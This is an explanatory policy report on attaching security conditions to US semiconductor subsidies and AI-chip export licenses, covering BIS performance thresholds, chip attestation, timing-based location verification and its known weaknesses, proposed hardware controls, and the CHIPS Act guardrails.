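# Attaching safety and security conditions to semiconductor subsidies and export licenses

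## What does it mean to attach a condition to a chip subsidy or an export license?

A condition on a chip subsidy or an export license is a duty that a firm accepts in return for something a government controls, such as money to build a factory or permission to sell a chip abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department holds most of both powers. It awards grants and loans to chipmakers under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licenses that firms need to export advanced chips. Officials have used these powers mainly to bring manufacturing home and to keep the fastest chips out of China. A newer question is whether they could also use them to make chips more secure. For instance, a government could license only chips that can report their location, or require buyers to guard them.

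### Who makes an AI chip, and why governments count them

Few companies handle every step between designing an AI chip and running it in a data center. Nvidia, the leading designer, sells the finished chips but owns no chip factory. It sends its designs to a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, which prints them onto silicon wafers. SK hynix of South Korea and a few rivals supply the high-bandwidth memory that holds data for the processor, and a packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one unit. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro then mounts the chips, often eight to a machine. Finally, a cloud operator such as Amazon or Microsoft installs the servers and rents out computing time over a network. The customer may be in another country and never handle the chip. Export lawyers call this remote access.

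BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it controls these chips because developers use them to train advanced AI models, which a state can use to improve weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. Even a small number of chips can matter. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, point to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that reportedly relied on a few thousand H800 chips for models that drew worldwide attention. Three thousand of these chips fill 375 eight-chip servers. The H800 was a slower version of an American data-center chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market and could lawfully sell there until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023.

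A few thousand chips are not enough to put a company among the largest developers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counted 200,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation in one American cluster, xAI's Colossus, as of June 2025 (*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, 2025). But the DeepSeek case suggests that good engineers can do a lot with a shipment small enough to go unnoticed, so a license condition that fails for one buyer in a hundred may still be a serious failure.

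### Money, permission and excuse

Money is the simplest of the three levers. Congress gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and authority for $75 billion in loans, according to the National Governors Association's *CHIPS and Science Act* resource page. The department signs an award for "up to" a stated sum and pays it out as the firm reaches construction, production and commercial milestones. In December 2024 it awarded SK hynix up to $458 million in grants and up to $500 million in loans toward a $3.87 billion plant in Indiana that will package memory for AI chips. The grant covers about 12 percent of the cost, and Samsung's grant of up to $4.745 billion covers about 13 percent of the more than $37 billion it is spending on factories in Texas. Grants of that size limit the conditions the government can set, because a firm that finds a condition too costly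 can build without the grant or build elsewhere.

The 2022 law also created a tax credit for 25 percent of a firm's investment in chip manufacturing. The credit is worth roughly twice as much to Samsung as its grant, but it gives officials less room to bargain. A firm that meets the law's requirements claims the credit on its tax return, without signing a contract in which the Commerce Department could set further conditions.

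An export license is permission to ship a product abroad. A designer or server maker that wants to ship a powerful AI chip to China must apply to BIS, which can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. Firms will promise more for a license when the buyer badly needs the chip. IFP estimated that China would make only 1 to 2 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, measured by computing power, which leaves Chinese buyers with few substitutes. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that this can last. They point to Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which failed to stop rivals in America and continental Europe from acquiring the technology. Beijing can also make a license useless by banning the import, as Chinese regulators did with the H20, another chip that Nvidia had made less powerful for China.

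The third lever is to excuse some firms from a general rule if they meet certain conditions, as a license exception does. BIS lets exporters ship certain powerful chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, such as top-end gaming cards, without a license, but they must notify the bureau before shipping to China. The remote-access rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, added license requirements for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with American headquarters, provided that the exporter reports the transaction.

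Tariffs create the same opportunity. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that every H200, the Nvidia chip that Washington cleared for sale to China in the winter of 2025–26, must pass through American territory for inspection and incur a 25 percent import duty on the way. An exemption from that duty would be worth a good deal to a seller, and a government could ask for security measures in exchange.

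Subsidies and export licenses do not reach the same firms. Factory grants go to foundries, memory makers and packagers, while the applicant for an export license is usually the company that sells the chip. Nvidia's engineers would have to add any new security function to its chips, and the company needs export licenses, but it builds no factories for the Commerce Department to subsidize. BIS also has some control over foundries, because it presumes that an advanced logic chip leaving a foundry is a controlled data-center chip unless the foundry can show otherwise, for instance with a datasheet from a BIS-approved designer.

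### How BIS measures a chip

Most AI chips need a license because of a single number, total processing performance (TPP). BIS restated the definition in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips calculate faster but less precisely with shorter numbers, so the formula multiplies speed by bit length to put chips on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.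 If a chip handles several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest score.

A data-center chip falls under the strictest control if its TPP is at least 4,800. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls under the same control if its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92.

Nvidia's H200 datasheet can mislead someone calculating the chip's TPP. It lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, but this assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data, doubling its nominal rate. BIS counts only dense arithmetic, which doesn't use the shortcut, so the correct input is half that, 1,979. *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the same dense figure. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The datasheet rate already counts each multiply-accumulate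 step as two operations, so the factor of 2 is not applied again.

The H20 shows how closely designers work to the rule's thresholds. By IFP's figures, it performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400, one of the rule's lower thresholds.

TPP is a rough guide to how useful a chip is to its buyer. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the TPP of Nvidia's more advanced B300 at 3.54 times that of the H200. But the B300 reaches that score with 4-bit arithmetic, and IFP found in December 2025 that developers were not yet using 4-bit arithmetic in a way that exploited this speed in training. At 8 bits, by IFP's figures, an eight-chip B300 server performs 36 quadrillion operations per second and an eight-chip H200 server performs 16 quadrillion, a ratio of 2.25. TPP also leaves out memory speed, which often determines how fast a chip can run a trained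 model.

### Presumption of denial and case-by-case review

BIS judges each license application under a review policy that it has announced in advance. Under a presumption of denial, the bureau refuses unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason to approve. The 2023 rule applied this policy to advanced AI chips bound for China, and it remains in place for the most powerful ones. Under case-by-case review, the bureau weighs each application on its merits and may still refuse.

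In January 2026, BIS moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Case-by-case review now covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they are exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. The H200 is below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Shipments sent to China directly from a third country still face a presumption of denial, which helps explain why chips made in Taiwan travel to China through the United States.

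The change matters for conditions because a firm has little reason to promise anything when it expects a refusal. BIS predicted about 100 more license applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when each case is reviewed individually. But an application gets that review only if the exporter provides a set of certifications or commits to providing them before export. Otherwise, the presumption of denial applies again. The review policy therefore acts partly as a condition before BIS has issued any license.

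### What a condition binds

A product condition concerns the chip itself. For example, BIS might license a model only if the chip can confirm that it is still in the country named on its license. American export rules have already changed chip designs, but through performance limits rather than product conditions. Nvidia slowed the links between chips in the H800 to stay within a 2022 limit on data transfer, without promising the government anything. A product condition could instead require designers to add a feature. None of the nine certifications in the January 2026 rule requires a new function in the chip. The closest is a test in which an independent American laboratory checks that a sample from each shipment performs as the exporter described.

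A customer condition concerns the buyer and the place where the chips end up. The seller might have to show that the buyer screens its own clients, locks and guards its data center, and keeps forbidden parties from logging in. An exporter of H200s, for instance, must submit the buyer's screening procedures to BIS. Remote access is the hardest of these to police, because a firm can use a chip's full power without anyone moving it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as a way to stop firms from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

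A recipient condition governs the conduct of the firm that takes the benefit, especially where it builds and with whom it shares technology. The best-known example is the CHIPS Act's guardrails, which restrict recipients' expansion in China and other countries of concern. Other conditions are more specific. GlobalWafers, a maker of silicon wafers, agreed as part of its award to convert some of its plant in Sherman, Texas, to produce silicon carbide wafers, which are used in electric vehicles and clean-energy equipment. The Commerce Department included this condition because it wanted a domestic source of the material.

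### When a firm breaks a condition

The simplest way to enforce a condition on a subsidy is to withhold the next installment from a firm that misses a milestone or breaches its award, which the Commerce Department can do without going to court. Once it has paid, the department must rely on clawback, the right to take money back. The CHIPS Act allows it to recover up to the full award from a recipient that breaks the limits on expansion abroad. Withholding money is easier than recovering it, so the government's leverage weakens as the factory nears completion and less money remains to be paid. A duty to keep chips secure, however, would have to last as long as the factory makes them.

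If an exporter breaks a license condition, BIS can revoke the license and bar the firm from exporting. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, for each violation it can also impose a civil penalty of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation is a crime, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Federal prosecutors have brought criminal cases over attempts to smuggle H100 and H200 chips into China. A firm that ignores the terms of a license exception faces the same penalties, because the exception no longer applies and the firm has exported a controlled chip without a license.

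BIS also has a milder tool that does not require proof of wrongdoing. Under the January 2026 rule, it can disqualify a testing laboratory at any time and for any reason. All exporters that use the laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they name a qualified replacement.

All of these penalties work best on companies with money, staff or future business within US reach. A data center in China that breaks a promise about remote users may have nothing within US reach. BIS can block further shipments to it and can punish the exporter if the exporter lied or ignored warning signs, but revoking a license does not disable chips the buyer has already installed.

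## What could a condition ask a chip to do?

An exporter can only promise what its chips can do. Nvidia's current data-center chips already have some useful security functions. The company could add others through firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip's hardware, but the rest would require new chip designs. How soon a condition could apply depends largely on which kind of function it requires. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has estimated that a firmware update for location checks could take as little as six months. Major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

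The idea of using chips to enforce policy gained attention in January 2024, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*. RAND, a research institute, published work on hardware governance the same year. Researchers have since worked out many of the designs and tested a few. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by whether they monitor chips, verify claims or enforce rules, and rates each one's feasibility on a four-point scale. Enforcement is the least developed category. According to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), most enforcement mechanisms are still policy proposals, not designs an engineer could build.

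### What chips on the market can already do

Each time a chip with secure boot starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, made with the maker's private key. Without this check, a buyer could install a modified version that leaves out a safeguard. Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell chips have secure boot. But older firmware also carries a valid signature, so an owner might return to a version that predates the safeguard. The H100 appears to have some protection against such rollbacks, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates that protection as probably not secure enough. If so, a firmware safeguard might require new chips.

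Remote attestation gives a regulator evidence that secure boot alone does not, because it lets an outsider check a chip over a network. During startup, the chip computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each piece of firmware it loads. When a verifier sends a request, the chip signs these hashes with a private key that no other chip has. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the maker's reference list. The open-source tool *cgpu-attest*, from the developer doflink, does this for the H100, H200 and Blackwell chips, and Intel (2026) offers a commercial service for the H100 and B200.

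A valid reply shows that a genuine chip with approved firmware answered, but not where the chip is, who is using it or for what. It is still better evidence than a serial number, because a dummy server can carry a copied serial-number sticker but cannot sign a reply. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment that accuses smugglers of showing inspectors such dummies.

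### How signal timing locates a chip

Among on-chip features, location verification has the most support as a new condition. GPS works poorly for this because data-center walls often block the signals and an attacker can forge them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that newer satellite services with authenticated signals could resist forgery better. But most proposals instead estimate a chip's location by timing signals sent over the internet, which IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) identified as the most promising approach.

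The method needs landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A landmark sends the chip an unpredictable number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond (ms), so:

distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × speed of light

The formula halves the time because the signal has to go to the chip and back. Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 5 ms. Light travels 1,500 km in that time, so the chip is at most 750 km away. A circle of that radius around Singapore includes all of peninsular Malaysia but no part of mainland China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal would have to travel 5,200 km there and back, which takes at least about 17 ms.

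Real replies are slower because light travels at only about 200 km per ms in optical fiber, cables take detours, and congestion adds a few milliseconds. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 300 km from Singapore, might take 10 ms to reply. The circle would have a radius of 1,500 km, which still excludes Shenzhen. At 20 ms the radius would be 3,000 km, and the reply could come from either Malaysia or southern China.

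Landmarks therefore need to be close to where the chips should be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned design note that builds on the IAPS study of the same name, recommends extra landmarks near sensitive borders, such as the one between Taiwan and China. Each landmark would time about 20 exchanges with the chip and keep the fastest time, since network trouble can only lengthen a reply. With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

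A regulator could shrink every circle by a third by assuming that signals travel at fiber speed, but the result would then depend on that assumption. This helps explain why experts seem to disagree about whether a chip can appear closer than it is. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper by an advocacy group and a seller of location checks, calls this physically impossible. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fiber and very fast links could make it possible. No signal can travel faster than light, but a system calibrated on ordinary internet traffic could place a chip too close if its owner has an unusually direct connection.

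### Delays, relays and stolen keys

An owner who wants to hide a chip's location can easily slow its replies. This widens the circle in which the chip could be, eventually to include almost any location. A slow reply therefore doesn't show that a chip has moved, though a fast one is good evidence that it is nearby. A license would have to require fast replies and treat slow or missing ones as grounds for investigation. Mulligan (2025), in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, points out that an implausibly wide area could be a warning sign.

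A relay is a machine in the permitted country that forwards the landmark's request to a chip somewhere else. A relay alone achieves little, because the real chip still has to sign the reply, and the extra distance measurably delays that reply. A copied private key is a more serious threat, because it would let a machine in the permitted country sign replies immediately while the chip runs abroad.

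Experts differ on how hard it is to steal a key. ASF and GeoComply describe the key as unextractable. James Petrie, a compute-security specialist at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told Mulligan that it sits directly on the chip and is difficult to remove. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, are less confident. They note that Nvidia did not design the security system that relies on these keys to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access, and that specialized laboratory instruments might be able to extract them. A smuggler has physical access, but each chip has its own key, so the smuggler would probably have to repeat the work for every chip, which would be expensive for a shipment of thousands.

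Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their manufacturing differences instead. Before sale, the maker would run a test program on each chip with many random inputs and record the results. A landmark would later send the chip one of those inputs and compare the chip's result with the record. They tried this on 24 rented H200s, with two inputs and ten runs of each. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100 percent. They have not yet tested whether the fingerprints survive transport, temperature changes and years of use.

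Timing is a bigger problem for this method, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. A signal takes 17 ms to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back, only 0.6 percent of the run time, so an owner could hide the move by making the program run slightly faster. A signed reply takes much less computing, which leaves less room to hide a delay.

Timing also can't locate a chip that is switched off. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method works only after a data center has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it misses diversion during shipping and storage. A regulator would notice a missing shipment only if it had a register of the chips expected to respond. The method doesn't detect remote access either, because a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents over the internet is still at its licensed location.

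### What the demonstrations found

Developers have built a rudimentary version of timing-based location verification for Nvidia's H100. The chip proved its identity through attestation, and servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, acted as landmarks, which suggests that a regulator could rent landmarks instead of building its own. IAPS estimated that a global network would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware. These costs are very small relative to Nvidia's business.

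In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured how precisely timing can locate a rented machine. For a server with a B200 chip, they used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices around the world. They discarded one probe whose reply was impossibly fast, probably because its registered location was wrong. The other 168 placed the server within 44 km of the data center the provider named and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest probe received its reply in 0.79 ms, which puts the machine within 79 km of that probe, based on the speed of light in fiber.

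Precision depends heavily on where the landmarks are. For an older chip farther from its nearest reliable probe, the same method gave an error of up to 270 km. In a test with only 30 reference points, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the timing could not rule out that a machine in Sofia was in Reykjavik.

These results are better evidence about machines than about chips, because the probes timed replies from a network port on the server, not a signed answer from the processor. Alpay and Alpay identified the processor separately, using a fingerprint based on tiny differences in how quickly it reads memory, and bound both results together in one record. They argue that this defeats relays. But the timed reply did not itself contain the fingerprint, so the evidence is weaker than a signed and timed answer from the chip would be.

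Nvidia has developed its own location software. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters story from December 2025, reported that the company had demonstrated it privately. The software estimated a chip's location from the delay in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers, and an Nvidia official compared the software's precision to that of other internet services. Customers could choose whether to install it. Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips, which have more attestation features than the older Hopper and Ampere generations, and was looking at options for the older chips.

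The monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available and free. It tracks power, temperature and faults, and checks firmware integrity daily. Nvidia's announcement does not mention signal timing. It describes a map that groups machines by the site where the customer enrolled them, which helps an honest operator but would not be enough for a regulator. The service attests only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, so it excludes the H200, a Hopper chip that Washington now licenses for China case by case. The H200 does support attestation through other tools.

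If a license required location verification, Nvidia would have to do more than release an optional monitoring program. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a firmware update would have to give each chip a secret key, store the key securely and provide a narrow channel for answering landmarks. Exporters could install the update before shipment. For H200s bound for China, a convenient time would be when they pass through the United States for inspection, as they already do.

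*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that timing-based tracking is two to four years from ready, while IAPS thought the firmware could be done in six months. A regulator could start with a basic version that catches careless smugglers, but that version would be unlikely to stop a government with a good laboratory.

### What would need new hardware

Tamper evidence would show whether someone had opened or altered a chip, for instance through a seal that breaks or a sensor that records the intrusion. It would give a regulator more reason to trust the chip's other reports. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that GPUs now on the market, including the H100, lack it. They also lack sealed logs, records that the owner cannot rewrite. Firmware can't add a physical seal, but a manufacturer could build one into future chips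 or perhaps fit a protective enclosure around existing ones.

A limit on linking chips would let a buyer use a small group of them but not combine thousands to train a very large model. The H800's slowed links were a crude version of this. Newer designs would control which chips can work together. Under one proposal, called encrypted cluster formation, chips would encrypt the data they exchange so that only members of an approved group could read it. O'Gara and colleagues discuss using hardware both to limit the size of a cluster and to report its configuration. The report would give a regulator evidence that a buyer had not assembled a larger cluster than its license allowed. Nobody has shipped a chip with this kind of control. It would also do little to restrict a buyer who only wants to run trained models, since many models need only a few chips.

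A renewable usage license would stop or slow a chip unless it regularly received a new authorization. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk from May 2025, US Representative Bill Foster described owners having to reconnect periodically with an entity controlled by "trusted democracies" to confirm that they still had permission. He wanted the government to study the idea, not mandate it. Unlike revoking an export license, a usage license would affect chips that a buyer has already installed.

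Petrie (2025) has designed hardware that would scatter thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block would check for a signed authorization, so an attacker could not defeat the system by disabling one switch. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The design seems to need little chip area, but a manufacturer would have to build it into a new chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* proposes a less drastic control, in which a chip normally runs at full speed and slows down only when necessary.

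The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) introduced. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate "guarantee processor" that would monitor how the AI chip is used, inside an enclosure that protects both from tampering. Developers could update the rules it enforces, so regulators would not need to settle every condition before the chip was made. In principle, it could verify many kinds of claims about a chip's use without revealing the owner's data. FlexHEG exists only as a design, and the Institute for Progress' *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification* calls for a publicly funded research program to develop the missing technology.

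Retrofitting existing servers may be a middle option between updating firmware and designing a new chip. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to add security hardware to two H100 servers, with 16 chips in all, at a government-funded research institute. The new components would check the servers' firmware, sign records of power use and restrict network traffic. The project also aims to detect when someone moves the chips without authorization. Independent security testers would try to defeat the system, following a test plan that the institute sets without Lucid's review, and the partners would publish the results even if the system failed. Lucid expects this to take 18 months and acknowledges that nobody knows how to scale it to a hundred thousand chips. If it works, a license could require extra equipment around a chip long before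 redesigned chips reached the market.

### The risks these features create

A security feature can also create new vulnerabilities. The risk is smallest for location checks, which need only a short signed reply and no access to the owner's data. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory location verification, argues in *The Chip Security Act* that the software could neither disable a chip nor see what it was computing. That is plausible if the firmware only sends that reply. But any new channel into a chip might have a bug that attackers could exploit, and a false alarm could put an honest customer under investigation.

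Usage licenses carry a much greater risk because they let someone outside the data center switch chips off. An attacker who blocked the renewal service could shut down every chip that depended on it, and an ordinary network failure could do the same if owners had no grace period. Foreign buyers would also have to trust Washington never to use this power against them in an unrelated dispute. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switches, back doors or hardware tracking, and Chinese regulators have already questioned the company about back doors.

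Hardware that reports how customers use their chips also raises privacy concerns. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) includes among its unsolved questions how to design trusted hardware that does not allow excessive surveillance. Even power readings, which data centers already collect, could reveal when a company is training a model.

FlexHEG's designers want to make their system fully open source so that buyers can check what it does. But a system with updatable rules also needs someone to approve the updates. Whoever holds that power could later impose a rule that the buyer never agreed to, such as a limit on the models the buyer may train. A license that required such a chip would have to specify who could change the chip's rules and whether the buyer could refuse a change.

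## What do chip subsidies already require, and could they require secure chips?

The CHIPS Act already attaches security conditions to its subsidies, but most of them govern where recipients build and whom they work with. Neither the statute nor the guardrails rule requires a recipient to put a security function in a chip. The Commerce Department could ask for one in a future award, but the factory owners who receive most of the money don't design AI chips.

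### The limits on expansion in China

The guardrails come from the 2022 law, codified as *Semiconductor incentives*, and from a 2023 rule that adds specific numbers, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that runs the subsidy program, issued the rule. For ten years after an award, a recipient may not take part in a significant transaction that materially expands chip manufacturing capacity in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The ban also covers the rest of its corporate group, generally companies linked by at least 80 percent ownership. It was still in force in June 2026, according to *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions* in the online Code of Federal Regulations.

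An expansion is material if it adds more than 5 percent to the capacity recorded in the firm's agreement. Only growth from a new cleanroom, production line or other physical space counts, so a firm can install better machines in rooms it already has. The original wording mentioned only existing plants, which left some doubt about whether a new plant counted. NIST amended the wording in December 2023 to cover new construction.

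There are two exceptions, both for legacy chips. For logic chips, legacy means the 28-nanometer generation or older, and AI processors are several generations newer. Suppose a recipient's agreement records a plant in China that starts 100,000 wafers a year. If the plant makes advanced chips, the firm may add space for another 5,000 wafers a year over the whole decade. If it makes legacy chips, the firm may add just under 10,000. To add more, the firm must show that the new capacity makes legacy chips and that at least 85 percent of the plant's output, by value, ends up in final products used or consumed in the country of concern. A plant could sell every chip to a Chinese phone maker and still fail this test if the phone maker exported most of its phones.

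Some chips made with old processes don't count as legacy chips. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Final National Security Guardrails for CHIPS for America* says the department worked with the Defense Department and intelligence agencies to list chips critical to national security, including those for quantum computers and radiation-hardened systems.

The other guardrail bars recipients from knowingly doing joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or licensing technology to one, if the work relates to a product that raises national security concerns. Such entities include companies based in the four countries, companies elsewhere in which one of those governments holds at least 25 percent, and firms on BIS's blacklist, the Entity List. The products include electronics that BIS controls for national security or regional stability reasons, among them advanced AI chips. Work already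 under way when the rule appeared may continue if the recipient's agreement lists it.

### What chipmakers won and lost in 2023

NIST proposed the guardrails in March 2023 and received 27 submissions, many of them from chipmakers and their trade associations. The final rule, published that September, was looser in several respects:

| Issue | March 2023 proposal | September 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
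| Transactions covered | Those worth $100,000 or more in total over the agreement | Those that each firm's agreement defines as significant |
| What counts as expansion | Growth from new equipment as well as new space | Growth from new physical space only |
| Measuring capacity | Monthly | Yearly |
| Patent licensing | Restricted | Exempt |
| Work on international technical standards | No exemption | Exempt |
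| Stacked legacy chips | Never legacy | Legacy, unless the maker uses advanced stacking methods |
| Chinese citizens | Possibly covered anywhere in the world | Covered only while in a country of concern |

Ebrahimi (2023), in *CHIPS China Guardrails*, argues that many of these concessions removed costs that Congress had never meant to impose. Patents are already public, for instance, so a ban on licensing them would have cost firms money without keeping anything secret. NIST refused chipmakers' requests to raise the 5 and 10 percent limits and to lower the 85 percent test. TSMC and a South Korean industry association wanted the research ban to cover only companies already on American export blacklists, but NIST kept it broader than export controls. NIST warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the guardrails may be stricter than a BIS license, so a firm could have a license for a project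 and still lose its award over it.

Firms also objected to having to find out where their chips end up. They told NIST that chips often pass through a long chain of distributors and device makers, and asked it to count only the first sale. NIST refused because the first buyer might put the chips in goods for another market. It acknowledged that some firms would need new tracking systems and expected them to build them. The duty applies only to firms that want the exception for legacy plants, and compliance is measured by share of output rather than chip by chip. It is still a useful precedent for customer safeguards, because the department has already told chipmakers that it won't accept not knowing their end users as an excuse.

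Ebrahimi suggests that the program met less resistance than a general ban would have, because a company that disliked the terms could turn down the money. That option would also reduce resistance to a chip-security condition. But the guardrails mostly restrict what firms do in China, and the industry won many of its exemptions where the proposal affected ordinary business with customers, such as repairs, product sales and outsourced packaging. A security condition would affect the products customers order, so recipients would probably bargain harder.

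### How the department would find and punish a breach

A subsidy recipient must notify the Commerce Department of any planned transaction that might materially expand its capacity in a country of concern, even if it believes an exception applies. Its chief executive or an equivalent officer certifies the notice, and a false statement is a crime. The department then has 90 days to make an initial decision, not counting time spent waiting for more information. If the department rules against the firm, the firm has 14 days to ask for reconsideration, and the department has 60 days to reply. If the firm loses again, it has 45 days to certify that it has dropped the plan. The department can also start a review on its own, including after a tip from a third party, and can suspend payments once it makes an initial finding of a violation.

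Officials can waive repayment for a banned expansion if the firm signs and keeps to a mitigation agreement, in which it accepts new duties that reduce the risk. If the recipient knowingly breaks the ban on research and licensing, the law requires them to recover the full subsidy. For breaches by a parent or sister company, NIST gave itself a range of milder remedies.

Full repayment is a severe penalty because it does not depend on the size of the breach. Samsung could owe up to $4.745 billion for even a small forbidden licensing deal, while BIS's civil penalties for export violations generally rise with the value of the transaction. But officials may hesitate to demand billions over a minor lapse, and lapses in chip security would often be minor, such as an incomplete record or a late firmware update. NIST's flexible approach to related companies would be a better model for a security condition.

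Violations would also be harder to detect. NIST expected at most ten notices a year and estimated that reviewing them would cost about $110,000. It saw little need for elaborate monitoring because a new chip plant takes years to build, needs expensive equipment and attracts the trade press. A weak security feature would not be visible from outside the factory, so the department would have to test samples of chips and audit records, which takes engineers as well as licensing officers. Outsiders could do little to help, because the compliance records that recipients submit are confidential by law, with few exceptions.

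### Profits, buybacks and security plans

The first competition for manufacturing grants, which opened in February 2023, added financial terms. NIST's *Protecting U.S. Taxpayers* (2023) describes a profit-sharing requirement for firms that receive more than $150 million in direct funding. If a project's returns exceed the firm's own forecast by more than an agreed margin, the firm must give the government part of the excess. Officials negotiate the terms for each award and may waive the requirement only in exceptional circumstances. The requirement gives applicants a reason not to understate their expected profits to get a larger grant. It does not cover smaller awards, such as the award of up to $32 million that NIST lists for Corning's glass plant in New York.

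Recipients may not spend CHIPS money on stock buybacks or dividends, but the law does not stop them from buying back shares with their own money. The Commerce Department asked applicants to describe their buyback plans for the next five years and favored those that promised restraint. It could likewise give extra credit to applicants that volunteer to make their chips secure. Firms that found this too costly could still apply, so the department would risk losing fewer projects than with a requirement.

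The statute itself imposes several security duties on applicants. An applicant must have a workable plan to find and reduce security risks in its supply chain, including risks to confidentiality and integrity. If it will produce, assemble or package chips, it must also have policies against cloning, counterfeiting and relabeling them. It must identify its planned customers, or at least the types of customers. The standard terms that NIST publishes for manufacturing awards forbid recipients from spending the money on certain Chinese telecommunications and surveillance equipment. They also generally require progress reports at least twice a year.

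These duties are broad, and the statute sets no technical standard for meeting them. A firm could satisfy the anti-counterfeiting requirement with careful records and inspections, without giving any chip an electronic identity. The department could still build on these duties, since a condition on customer checks or chip marking would extend what applicants must already do.

### What Europe and Japan ask for

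Ebrahimi wrote in 2023 that no other chip-producing nation had tied its subsidies to national security compliance in this way, mainly because none was as determined to slow China's progress. Conditions in Europe and Japan have mostly concerned domestic supply. Plants with special status under the EU Chips Act of 2023 can be required to prioritize certain orders during a supply crisis. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden, for which the European Commission approved €5 billion in German aid in 2024, accepted that duty and agreed to share unexpectedly high profits with Germany.

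Japan offered up to 476 billion yen for TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto on the condition that the company keep producing there for at least ten years and raise output when chips are scarce. These conditions resemble the American milestones and profit sharing more than the guardrails. They concern how many chips a plant makes and who gets them first, so U.S. policymakers can learn little from them about making the chips themselves more secure.

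### A foundry prints what the designer sends

A foundry can't add secure boot or a location check to a customer's chip. Altering the design without permission would be the kind of tampering that supply-chain rules are meant to prevent. Memory makers have even less control over the processor.

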